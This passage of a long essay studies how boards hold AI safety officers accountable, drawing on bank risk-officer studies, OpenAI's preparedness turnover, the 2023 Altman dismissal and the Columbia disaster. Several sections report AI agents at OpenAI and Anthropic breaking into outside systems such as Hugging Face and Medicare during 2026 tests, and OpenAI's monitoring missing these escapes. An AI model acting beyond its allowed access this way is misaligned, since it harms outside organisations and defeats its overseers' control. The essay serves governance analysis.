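This is the closest thing to evidence for giving a safety officer a direct line to the directors, but it comes from a single crisis and few banks with such a line. Those banks may also have had better directors, who asked for the direct line because they already took risk seriously. Share returns also measure only what happened to the owners, so a bank that the government rescued could have done well for its shareholders and badly for taxpayers.

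### Risk officers and risky derivatives

In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) followed 157 large American banks from 1995 to 2010. They found that banks that appointed a chief risk officer went on to hold more new, complex derivatives, such as credit default swaps, in which one party pays another if a borrower fails to repay.

The three sociologists offer two explanations. One is that the new officers saw their job as seeking the highest return for a given amount of risk, as they had learned to do, rather than making the bank as cautious as possible. They thought the new derivatives were a good way to get that return. The other is that the appointment made everybody else less careful. Traders and executives could take bigger risks with a clear conscience because the bank now had an expert to worry about them. Psychologists call a similar effect in individuals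 moral licensing, as when somebody who went for a run feels entitled to a second dessert.

The study counts banks' derivatives holdings rather than their losses, which limits what it can show about danger. A bank can buy a credit default swap to insure a loan, or sell one as a bet that the borrower will repay. A bank might also have appointed a risk officer because it already planned to expand in derivatives and wanted to prepare or to satisfy its regulator.

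### Why a weak officer may be worse than none

These results may be consistent because the studies measured different things. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin measured whether a bank had appointed a risk officer. Ellul and Yerramilli gave a bank a high score only if its officer also had rank and pay, and Aebi, Sabato and Schmid measured access to the board. Appointing an officer could make a bank less careful, but giving the officer influence could more than offset that effect.

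Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI company's engineers find 40 of the 100 serious faults in a model when they know nobody will check their work. Once the company appoints a safety officer, they work less carefully and find only 10, leaving 90 for the officer.

faults found = 10 + 90*p*

Here *p* is the share of the remaining faults that the officer finds and gets repaired. A weak officer with *p* = 0.2 brings the total to 28, which is worse than having no officer, while a strong one with *p* = 0.5 brings it to 55. The officer has to find at least a third of the remaining faults and get them repaired before the company is safer than it was without one.

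In the Thursday case, the officer found the hole but might not get it repaired. If it stays unrepaired, that counts as a failure in *p*, however good the tests were. If the engineers had left the filter to the officer because they expected the officer to stop a bad release, the company would have been safer without the officer's post.

The example assumes that engineers relax just as much with a strong officer as with a weak one. They might relax more with a strong one, or they might work harder to avoid explaining a fault to someone who can stop their release. The bank studies do not settle this.

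### Why it is hard to establish the cause

Ideally, a regulator would give powerful risk officers to a randomly chosen half of a large group of banks, then compare how the two halves fared in a crisis. No regulator has done this, so researchers have to compare banks that chose their own arrangements. They can adjust for a bank's size and mix of business, but they cannot easily observe how cautious its leaders are.

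Following the same bank over time helps because some of its traits stay the same. If the bank's tail risk falls a year after it promotes its risk officer, those fixed traits cannot explain the change, but a new chief executive could, and so could a regulator who demanded both a stronger officer and safer loans after a bad inspection.

All three studies also depend heavily on a single crisis, that of 2008, which started in American housing. A risk officer who happened to distrust mortgages looked skilled that year but might have missed a different danger, such as a sudden rise in interest rates.

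Together, the studies are moderately good evidence that a risk officer's standing and access to the board matter more than the officer's title. They are much weaker evidence that a particular rule, such as a direct reporting line, would make a particular company safer.

### From banks to AI companies

At both banks and AI companies, a few specialists have to challenge colleagues who bring in the money, and most directors do not fully understand the products in question. Nobody had seen the new derivatives in a crisis, and the same is true of a new AI model, so the finding about derivatives may be more relevant to AI than the findings about ordinary lending.

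A bank's risk officer can learn from frequent small losses, such as loans that go bad each month and bad days on a trading desk. If a desk estimates a loss that it should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred, it should have two or three worse days in a normal year. If it has ten, the estimate is probably wrong, and the officer can show this with the bank's own records.

An AI safety officer who worries about catastrophe has almost nothing comparable. Suppose each release of a powerful model carries a 1 per cent risk of disaster, which would be very high. A company could make ten releases and still have about a 90 per cent chance of avoiding disaster. If an excellent officer cut the risk in half, that chance would rise to about 95 per cent. The excellent officer and a useless one would most likely have identical records, and so would their companies.

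When a bank makes bad loans, its own shareholders usually lose money, so its share price partly reflects the quality of its risk management. But most of the damage from a weapon built with an AI model's help would fall on people who own no shares in the company that developed the model, so the developer could have excellent returns for years despite terrible controls.

AI companies do have smaller, more frequent failures. Testers get past filters, agents go beyond their instructions, and outsiders find holes in monitoring systems. An internal audit team could record how many of these failures the company's own staff found first, how long the repairs took, and how often the company went ahead with a release before the repair. If the researchers who study banks had these figures from ten AI companies, they could begin to test, without waiting for a disaster, whether a stronger safety officer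 makes a difference.

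## What happens to officers after a failure or a refusal

A company that carefully counts its failures still has to decide what happens to the people responsible. A consequence for an officer is a change in their post, pay, powers or standing that follows a principal's judgement of what they did.

Suppose the company in the Thursday case released the model on Monday, and in October the safety officer moved to a team that builds health products. The move was a consequence of a failure if the directors had decided that the officer tested the filter badly, a consequence of a refusal if the chief executive wanted no more written objections, and ordinary turnover if the officer missed writing code. The staff list would look the same in all three cases. If the company rebuilt the filter but didn't ask who had approved the old one, it fixed a fault without judging anyone.

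An outsider who calls such a move a consequence needs evidence that somebody judged the officer and that the judgement led to the move, but usually only the move is public.

### OpenAI's heads of preparedness

Three people have led OpenAI's preparedness work since 2023, none of them for a full year.

| Head | In post | Next job | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Mądry | 2023 to July 2024 | Research on AI reasoning | OpenAI made no public announcement |
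| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | July 2024 to about March 2025 | A healthcare team, later recruiting | He wanted to return to hands-on work |
| Nobody | About March 2025 to February 2026 | | OpenAI had spread the work over several teams |
| Dylan Scandinaro | February to about July 2026 | Work on AI that improves itself | OpenAI called the wider reorganisation streamlining |

Mądry, a professor at MIT, was the first head of OpenAI's Preparedness team. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that OpenAI reassigned him days before a group of US senators wrote to Sam Altman about safety. A former senior employee told the publication that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". If that is right, the safety staff lost their most influential member. But the reassignment doesn't show that Altman or the board had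 judged his work, or that he had refused them anything.

Candela announced his move on LinkedIn in April 2025, three weeks after it happened. He described himself as an intern who was "back to building" after years in management. OpenAI told Obsolete that it had put all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, which meant that others were still doing much of his former job.

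In December 2025, OpenAI decided to appoint a dedicated head of preparedness again and advertised the post at a base salary of $550,000 plus shares, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). Altman hired Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026 and wrote that he would "sleep better tonight", as Mint's *'Things to move fast': Sam Altman hires ex-Anthropic engineer* reports.

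About five months later, Scandinaro moved to other work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded his team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this to the technology news site TNW, saying that its research leaders for cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement risks all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. In the reply, quoted in TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI did not name a new head of preparedness. Nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams now share the work.

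Jain was new as well. Her predecessor, Johannes Heidecke, left in July when OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wanted safety staff involved earlier and more directly in decisions about models and launches. News of Heidecke's departure came out around 10 July, ten days before OpenAI found that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, so he can't have lost his job because of that discovery.

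Many other executives were also leaving. TNW cites a count of twelve departures in 2026 by mid-August, including a chief revenue officer who left after eight months. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) attributes the recent changes mainly to strategy. Since sales executives left as quickly as safety officers, a short stay in a safety post is weak evidence that anyone was unhappy with the officer's safety work.

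### Asking a former officer to explain

Frequent turnover among officers causes trouble for a board even if each change had an innocent reason. If a flaw in a test takes a year to come to light and the average head of preparedness stays for eight months, the person who approved the test will usually have left the post by the time the directors want to ask about it.

Suppose that in September 2026 the directors wanted to know why staff had accepted a weak test in May. They could question Scandinaro, who had a different job by then, or Heidecke, who had left the company. They could also question Jain, who took over in July and could fairly reply that she had not made the decision. This is a version of Bovens's problem of many hands in which the people involved held the same job one after another.

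An officer who expects to move soon also has less reason to look for problems that take time to appear. The officer gets credit for a launch immediately, and a successor may be blamed for any hidden flaw found later.

Appointing a new officer has some advantages. Jain doesn't have to defend Scandinaro's decisions, so she might admit a fault that he would have explained away. TNW also gives a case for dividing the work among the teams that build the models, because a central risk office can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them. The board would still have one person to question as long as Jain keeps the job and can give orders to the people below her.

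An easy improvement would be a written handover that lists every open warning, every recent approval and the person responsible for each. A company could also hold former officers accountable for decisions they made in the post. British regulators did something similar when they fined Carlos Abarca five years after TSB's failed computer migration.

### Who answered for the agents' break-ins

During tests in 2026, AI agents at several companies got into outside organisations' computer systems without permission. The table shows what is publicly known about who was held accountable in four of these cases.

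| Case | Who found it | Who ordered the response | What the board did | Consequence for a named officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face found the break-in, and OpenAI later found that its agents were responsible | Not disclosed | The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversaw the review | None known |
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet again, September | OpenAI | Not disclosed | None known | None known |
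| OpenAI and Australian government websites, June | OpenAI, in August | Not disclosed | None known | None known |
| Anthropic's break-ins, disclosed in July | Anthropic disclosed them | Not disclosed | None known | None known |

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had been broken into. OpenAI, as a customer, asked the company the next day whether its own data was safe. An internal alarm went off on 19 July, and on 20 July, a week after the worst of the attack, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI later conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

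OpenAI (2026) announced that the SSC was overseeing the review and that the company was briefing it regularly on the new controls and their effects. OpenAI also planned to go through the completed review with the committee and the SAG. There is no public sign that the committee criticised anyone, though it may have done so privately. The OpenAI Foundation's appointment of Paul Christiano to the committee in September strengthened oversight but was not a judgment on any officer.

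CyberScoop reports that OpenAI blamed a systemic failure of alignment and security. That may well be accurate, and it is a fair reason not to single out one engineer. But people approved the testing procedures and decided that the early signals did not require a halt. A board could examine those decisions without blaming one person for the whole failure.

Chen came closest to answering personally for the failure. In an interview with MIT Technology Review, which Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises, he described the hacks as accidents during tests on his watch. He attributed the known escapes to a few models and to flawed procedures that OpenAI has since dropped. That can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI had just reported another escape that happened after it took preventive measures. Chen was still chief research officer at the time of the interview.

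### Pauses without a named decision-maker

The pauses interrupted OpenAI's research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then checked individual jobs before letting them resume. The two-week halt to reinforcement learning that it announced in August was in addition to this pause.

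OpenAI did not answer when asked exactly when that halt began, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*. Without a start date, outsiders can't tell whether the halt came before or after any particular advice from the SSC.

In late September OpenAI stopped training its newest models and said it would resume only with more safeguards. Mint's *OpenAI pauses AI training, launches 'extensive' review after multiple rogue agent incidents* counts this as the second halt in three months. OpenAI expected it might need to pause again. Soon afterwards it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra (see the section on performance tests).

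Glaese explained the August pause to reporters, and Altman wrote publicly about the September review, but neither necessarily gave the order. TNW points out that OpenAI had not disclosed who made the August decision, so the public cannot credit or blame anyone for it.

These measures were mostly repairs. The rule that staff should pause an activity after an unexplained alarm gave the safety, security and research teams more power. OpenAI made this change because its monitoring had failed, and there is no sign that it was rewarding or punishing anybody. Monitoring now adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it covers. The company bears that cost, and the repair can work without penalising any officer.

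### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta also disclosed a break-in by its models that summer.

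On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks. No Anthropic officer appears to have lost a job, pay or powers over the breaches. The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who oversees the resources for safety work, would be an obvious person for the directors to question, even if someone else misconfigured the tests.

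### The Australian hearing

On 18 June, already 19 June in Australia, an OpenAI agent obtained non-public statistics from a website of Medicare, the national health insurance system. Nobody noticed at the time. Documents that a minister tabled in parliament in November show how slowly the news travelled. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026):

- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach, after a review of billions of past agent runs.
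- On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for security tips from the public.
- On 11 September, the agency's staff read the email during a daily check.
- The prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

OpenAI gave notice 84 days after the breach. For at least 29 of those days, its security staff had a record of what had happened.

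Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew to Sydney and apologised to a parliamentary committee on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Altman had declined to appear. Kwon testified that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling those affected. When asked why nobody had gone straight to a minister, he said "people were thinking about this as a technical situation", according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*.

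That answer gives a believable reason but doesn't identify who made the decision. Kwon may have had no part in it. The hearing had most of what Bovens requires: OpenAI explained itself, members asked questions, and the committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the breach "utterly unacceptable". But the committee was not Kwon's principal and could not change his job or pay. Any resulting law or penalty would probably apply to the company, and only OpenAI can decide whether an officer should have given notice sooner.

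Anthropic sent Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, to the same inquiry. He testified that the company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar breaches of Australian government systems and found none. The committee could question him about his own work, which is generally more useful than an apology from a colleague. OpenAI could have sent Kwon to apologise and Jain or Chen to explain.

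OpenAI did change its conduct. Kwon promised that it would tell affected parties even when it had only partial information, and the week before the hearing it had alerted New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that it had also informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents. Public anger seems to have brought about this change, and no officer is known to have faced any consequences. That pressure arose only because the breach became public, and Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered it without OpenAI's email.

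### Pay that depends on safety

A board can cut an officer's pay without having to replace them. In 2024, Microsoft tied a third of the individual-performance part of senior executives' bonuses to cybersecurity, which is still one of the few published examples of such a measure at a large AI company. Much less than a third of their total pay is at stake. If the individual part made up 30 per cent of a bonus, security would decide 10 per cent of the bonus, and these executives receive most of their pay in shares.

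According to Microsoft's 2024 proxy statement, which reports executives' pay to shareholders, the chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked for a smaller cash bonus to reflect his accountability for cybersecurity, and the board cut it from about $10.7 million to $5.2 million. His total pay that year still came to about $79 million, so the cut was equal to around 7 per cent of his pay. Directors can also impose a penalty much more easily when the executive has asked for it.

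The cut was still made public, with a reason and the person's name. Nothing similar is known to have happened at OpenAI or Anthropic after the break-ins of 2026.

An officer who owns shares can gain more from a launch than they would lose by missing a safety target. Suppose an officer earns $550,000 a year, the salary OpenAI advertised, and owns shares worth $5 million. If a tenth of the salary depended on safety, the officer could lose $55,000, but a launch that raised the share price by 2 per cent would add $100,000 to the value of the shares.

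A company could hold back some of an officer's shares for several years and cancel them if the board finds that the officer hid a serious problem. The penalty would still apply after the officer changed jobs, which matters when heads of preparedness stay only months. But a chief executive could threaten to cancel the shares to make an officer withdraw an objection. Independent directors should therefore decide on any cancellation, and refusing to approve a release should never be grounds for it.

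### Punishment and concealment

Punishing officers for failures gives them a reason to hide failures. Suppose an officer discovers that a test they approved was faulty. An officer who cares only about their own career will keep quiet if

*qH* < *R*

where *q* is the chance that somebody else discovers the fault, *H* is the penalty for having hidden it, and *R* is the penalty for reporting it.

If a company takes $20,000 from anyone who reports a fault, and a hidden fault has a one in ten chance of being discovered, the penalty for hiding it has to exceed $200,000 before an officer will report it. If reporting costs nothing, even a small penalty for hiding is enough. The Medicare breach is close to the first case, because Australia apparently had little chance of discovering it on its own.

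Real officers also care about the people a model could harm, and a fault is harder to hide when colleagues know about it. But caring may not be enough to prevent concealment, since managers at the English ambulance trusts that altered their recorded response times presumably cared about patients too.

The opposite worry is that an officer who never faces consequences will have no real effect. A careless officer could approve every release and lose nothing, while product managers would learn that they can safely ignore a careful one. The events of 2026 only partly support this argument. OpenAI spent heavily on repairs and gave its staff more power to pause work, although no officer is known to have faced consequences. However, its agents escaped again in September, and its staff knew about the Medicare breach for a month before telling Australia.

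Boards have a much stronger case for punishing concealment, late notice and broken rules than for punishing an honest mistake that the officer reports at once. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he left, wants AI companies to have layers of redundancy like those at nuclear plants, so that one inevitable human error does not lead to disaster. In such a company, an officer who misses a hole in a filter has made a forgivable mistake. It is worse for an executive to remove the second check to save time.

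Prompt reporting should not excuse everything, or an officer could approve one reckless release after another and escape punishment by reporting each one. The directors could waive the penalty for a reported mistake and still replace an officer who keeps making mistakes. They could judge the officer by the British banking standard of whether a manager took reasonable steps to prevent the failure.

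An officer who refuses a release needs protection from consequences. There seems to be no public case of a safety officer at OpenAI or Anthropic losing their job for blocking a release. That is only mildly reassuring, because a company could call such a removal a reorganisation.

A board could require the independent directors' agreement and a written reason for any change to an officer's post, pay or powers in the year after the officer objects in writing to a release. Because a poor officer might file an objection just to keep the job, the directors could still approve a change after hearing both sides. In the Thursday case, the directors would speak to the officer before the October move and could ask whether the officer wanted it.

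## Informal accountability and whether it defeats formal rules

Even if the independent directors keep the officer from the Thursday case in the job, the chief executive can stop inviting the officer to planning meetings, and engineers who lost a bonus because of the delay can stop talking to the officer at lunch. Company rules rarely forbid either. A tester who sees this may decide to leave the next flaw out of the report.

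In *Living Accountability*, Romzek (2015) traces informal accountability to shared goals and repeated contact between people. Colleagues develop unwritten norms, notice who keeps them, and reward or punish each other without any official procedure, as when they shun a whistleblower. Formal and informal judgements can also conflict. As a young academic, she heard of a city manager who received a professional award at lunch and lost his job at that evening's city commission meeting.

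In 2012 Romzek and two colleagues set out a preliminary theory of informal accountability, based on interviews with senior administrators of nonprofit social services in four large metropolitan areas. The nonprofits needed one another to serve their clients, but none had authority over the others. They relied on shared norms, helpful behaviour, and informal rewards and punishments to maintain cooperation. Inside an AI company, these pressures operate alongside a hierarchy, so a colleague who is annoyed about a delayed launch may also have a say in the officer's next promotion.

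### The right to decide and control over the decision

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over the decision). A board can reverse almost anything a chief executive does, but directors who know little about a plan will usually approve it because they would probably do worse by guessing. The chief executive then has real authority over the plan, while the board keeps formal authority.

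In their model, a principal and an agent can carry out at most one of several projects, which all look alike until somebody investigates. The principal learns what each project is worth with probability *E*, and the agent does so with probability *e*. A principal who has learned this picks her own favourite. If only the agent has learned it, she accepts his recommendation. The agent therefore gets his way with probability

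(1 − *E*) × *e*

Suppose the directors have a 10 per cent chance of learning enough about the filter by Monday, and the chief executive has a 90 per cent chance. If these chances are independent, there is an 81 per cent chance that only the chief executive will have learned enough, in which case the chief executive's recommendation settles the matter. If the directors hire their own testers and raise their chance to 60 per cent, the figure falls to 36 per cent, even though the rules about who may decide stay the same.

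The model simplifies a great deal by assuming that people learn either everything or nothing, and that the principal's and agent's interests overlap enough that the principal prefers the agent's favourite project to no project. But a director who feared a catastrophe could sensibly refuse any release that the board did not understand.

In the model, a chief executive might also gain by keeping the board uninformed. Suppose the chief executive gets a benefit of *b* from their own favourite project and expects a share β of that benefit from the board's favourite. If the board learns the facts, the chief executive expects β*b*. If it doesn't, they expect *eb*, where *e* is the probability that they have learned the facts themselves and can go ahead with their own favourite. They gain from helping the board to learn only if β is greater than *e*. With β at 0.5 and *e* at 0.9, they do better by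 staying quiet. An officer can face the same choice about informing a chief executive who might search a detailed report for reasons to overrule it.

Aghion and Tirole list several things that give subordinates more real authority, including overloaded superiors and urgent decisions. They note that directors who get involved only once the annual report arrives usually have to approve it. Similarly, a director who receives test results on Friday for a Monday release usually has to approve the release.

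Aghion and Tirole see some benefit in a principal's loss of control, because an agent who expects to be overruled makes less effort to find good projects. In the same way, a safety officer whom the chief executive always overrules has less reason to spend a weekend looking for holes in a filter. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a superior can preserve a subordinate's initiative by developing a reputation for intervening only in important matters.

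### Promises that depend on the relationship

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) argue in *Informal Authority in Organizations* that nobody inside an organisation can truly hand over the right to decide, because the boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision and can only promise not to. Economists call such a promise a relational contract when no court would enforce it and the parties keep it because they value their future dealings with each other.

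The veto of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) may partly rest on a promise of this kind, since the published policy doesn't stop the chief executive from replacing the officer.

In a simple version of the theory, the chief executive keeps the promise if

gain from breaking it < *v* / *r*

where *v* is what a good relationship with the officer is worth each year, compared with what the company would have without it, and *r* is the yearly rate at which the chief executive discounts the future. If *v* is $10 million and *r* is 10 per cent, the relationship is worth $100 million. The chief executive will accept a delay that costs $30 million but not one that costs $300 million.

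If that is roughly how chief executives behave, an officer's informal veto will work in many small disputes and fail at the largest launches. The directors could then learn very little from a record of respected objections about how the chief executive would treat an expensive one. The relationship also becomes less valuable if the chief executive expects the officer to leave within a few months, as OpenAI's recent heads of preparedness did.

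Formal rules can help people keep such promises. Gibbons, Baker and Murphy (2022) review twenty years of their work on the subject in *From Incentives to Control to Adaptation* and recommend choosing the formal arrangement that leaves the parties least tempted to break their informal promises. If independent directors had to agree before anyone could remove the RSO, for example, the chief executive would gain less by trying.

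But a formal rule can also weaken a promise. If outside auditors could do most of the officer's work, the chief executive would lose less by alienating the officer, so *v* would be smaller and the promise easier to break. Gibbons and colleagues show that an imperfect formal alternative can be just good enough to make an informal arrangement impossible.

Lincoln Electric, a manufacturer, paid workers for each part they made and added a discretionary bonus for dependability, quality, ideas and cooperation. An AI company could similarly promise its safety officer a bonus for finding dangers that no list of tests covers. The officer would have to trust the directors to pay it after a discovery that stopped a launch.

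### Sources of informal pressure at AI companies

Anthropic's seven founders, who together hold most of the general votes, all came from OpenAI. Some of the company's leaders are also related by blood or marriage. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of the scaling policy, is married to Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister. An officer who quarrels with one of these people may find it awkward to work with the others. These ties don't show that anyone decided badly, and old friends and relatives may speak more frankly to each other than strangers would.

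Employees who own shares in their company have a reason to want its launches to go well, and OpenAI once used shares to keep departing employees quiet. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked them to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on its governance team, refused, even though he believed he was giving up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI dropped the condition and released former employees from most of these promises.

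Reputation among researchers works differently because no company controls it. Few people can do this work well, so a company known for ignoring them will struggle to recruit more. An officer whom other laboratories would gladly hire can also risk annoying a chief executive, while one who has spent years on a single company's internal procedures may have fewer places to go.

Employees can also act together, by signing a letter or threatening to leave. If one tester resigned over the filter, it would barely affect Monday's release, but if the whole engineering team resigned, the release would stop. This pressure can work for or against safety, depending on what the employees want.

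### The case that internal rules are ineffective

A sceptic can combine these pressures into an argument against relying on any of the rules in a company's safety policy:

1. Safety officers heed whoever controls their tenure and their standing among colleagues.
2. In AI companies, the founders or the chief executive control both.
3. A rule binds these people only if somebody outside their circle enforces it.
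4. Nobody outside it does so.

Therefore, internal rules are ineffective.

The argument doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. A chief executive could sincerely support the rule about filters and still find a reason why it should not apply on this particular Monday. The premises are claims about how people and companies behave, and some are more convincing than others.

### Whether officers follow those who control their careers

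The best-documented example is the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. Insulating foam hit its left wing about 82 seconds after launch on 16 January. Engineers tried several times to get pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, an independent panel, reported in August 2003 that NASA's organisational culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam. Staff from NASA's safety office attended the relevant meetings but said little and did not pass on the engineers' concerns. The office depended on the shuttle programme, whose decisions it was supposed to challenge, for money. One engineer wrote an email strongly objecting to the lack of pictures but did not send it because he did not want to go over his superiors' heads.

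The investigators also found that managers had reversed the usual burden of proof. Engineers normally had to show that a flight was safe, but this time they had to show that the foam had made it unsafe, which they could not do without pictures. An AI safety officer is in the same position if the chief executive will delay a release only after somebody proves that criminals would find the hole in the filter.

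Much of this supports the sceptic, but some of the safety staff may have kept quiet because they saw no danger. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and they had all returned safely. NASA's design rules did not allow such strikes, yet managers and engineers had gradually come to see them as a maintenance problem. Protecting the jobs of staff who held that view would not have made them speak up.

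The investigators recommended changes that would address both explanations. They wanted a technical authority to decide on every exception to the technical requirements. It would have its own funding from NASA headquarters and no responsibility for cost or schedule, so its staff could refuse an exception without risking their budget. They would also have to examine each repeated exception, which would make it harder for a dangerous one to become routine.

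People at AI companies have also defied those who control their careers. Kokotajlo refused to sign when he thought it would cost him most of his wealth. Jan Leike, who co-led a safety research team at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Both had good prospects elsewhere, and Leike soon joined Anthropic. These cases show that not everyone heeds the people who control their careers, but they don't show how common such independence is, because nobody can count the officers who disagreed and kept quiet.

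Resignations can also make a company less willing to listen to future objections. If the people most likely to object are also the most likely to leave, the remaining staff will be easier to overrule.

### Who had real authority at OpenAI in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI (2023) announced that Sam Altman would leave as chief executive and director. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board of the nonprofit that governed OpenAI had lost confidence in Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications", according to the statement quoted in TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*. The directors gave no examples.

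Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) cites a report that three others were also leaving, including Jakub Pachocki, then the director of research. Good Morning America reports that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department.

Murati tried to bring Altman back. After two days the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video streaming company Twitch, who threatened to resign unless they gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join Altman at Microsoft unless the board resigned. One signer was Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, who had voted to dismiss Altman days before.

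Altman returned as chief executive four days after the board removed him. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him, including Sutskever, left the board.

According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the law firm WilmerHale investigated Altman's dismissal and concluded that the board had acted within its broad discretion, though his conduct "did not mandate removal". The directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without telling important stakeholders in advance. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, reports that they also had not realised the dismissal would destabilise the company.

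Altman's reinstatement at OpenAI is strong evidence that formal authority over a chief executive can have very little effect in practice, but weaker evidence that the chief executive controls everyone. Altman could not have reinstated himself. He returned because Microsoft offered the employees jobs and nearly all of them were prepared to accept. They also had money at stake, since OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. A chief executive whom the staff disliked might not have been reinstated.

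The directors also made it difficult for anyone to support them. An engineer deciding whether to sign the letter knew that a popular chief executive was gone, that the company might collapse and that the board would not explain his removal. The directors can hardly have expected the staff to trust their judgement if even the replacement chief executive could not get evidence from them, though a detailed account might have changed few minds.

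WilmerHale attributed the crisis to a breakdown of trust between the board and Altman, not to concerns about product safety. *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman* (Techlife News, 2024) quotes a statement by two of the departed directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, which called "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight" unacceptable. If directors cannot rely on what a chief executive tells them, they cannot oversee safety either, whatever caused the dispute.

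Altman returned without his seat on the board and accepted an investigation. He regained the seat in March 2024, when the investigation was over. Still, a safety officer who watched those four days would have had good reason to doubt that a board could protect anyone from him.

### Whether rules need an outside enforcer

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, led by Sutskever and Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over the next four years. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and had never given it anything near that share. When Leike left, he wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI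 then broke up the team.

OpenAI disputes that the promise was to the team. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told US senators later in 2024 that OpenAI had always meant the 20 per cent for safety work across the whole company. The July 2023 wording leaves some room for this reading, although the same announcement introduced the team.

The promise would have been hard to enforce on either reading. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, it owed the team 20 units by July 2027 but no particular amount before then, so it could still claim to be on schedule after giving the team very little for ten months. OpenAI named nobody to measure the total or decide which projects counted as safety work. The promise therefore depended mostly on how much OpenAI's leaders valued their relationship with Sutskever and Leike. They probably valued it less after Sutskever voted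 to dismiss Altman, though no public document shows that this affected the team's share.

In the other disputed case, the rule did name somebody to apply it. A Deployment Safety Board run jointly by OpenAI and Microsoft was supposed to approve major releases of OpenAI's models. In June 2024 Kokotajlo told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India in late 2022 without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the test had used the model. It then confirmed that it had run small tests with an early version, and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand but had approved them later.

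OpenAI's directors learned of the lapse by accident. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that an employee stopped one of them on the way out of a six-hour board meeting, where nobody had mentioned it, and asked about it. The formal procedure had failed twice, since Microsoft did not wait for approval and management did not tell the directors. The directors found out through an informal conversation, but the formal rule still mattered because the employee could point to a missing approval without having to argue that the test was dangerous.

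Anthropic's filters for blocking work on chemical and biological weapons suggest that an internal rule can change what a company does even when nobody outside enforces it. Before 2026 the company's policy required strong protection against "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have achieved such strong protection without something like that rule. Researchers had to develop the filters, engineers had to build them into the product, and other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked. Many of these people had different bosses and other priorities, but they could all see from the rule what the company was trying to achieve.

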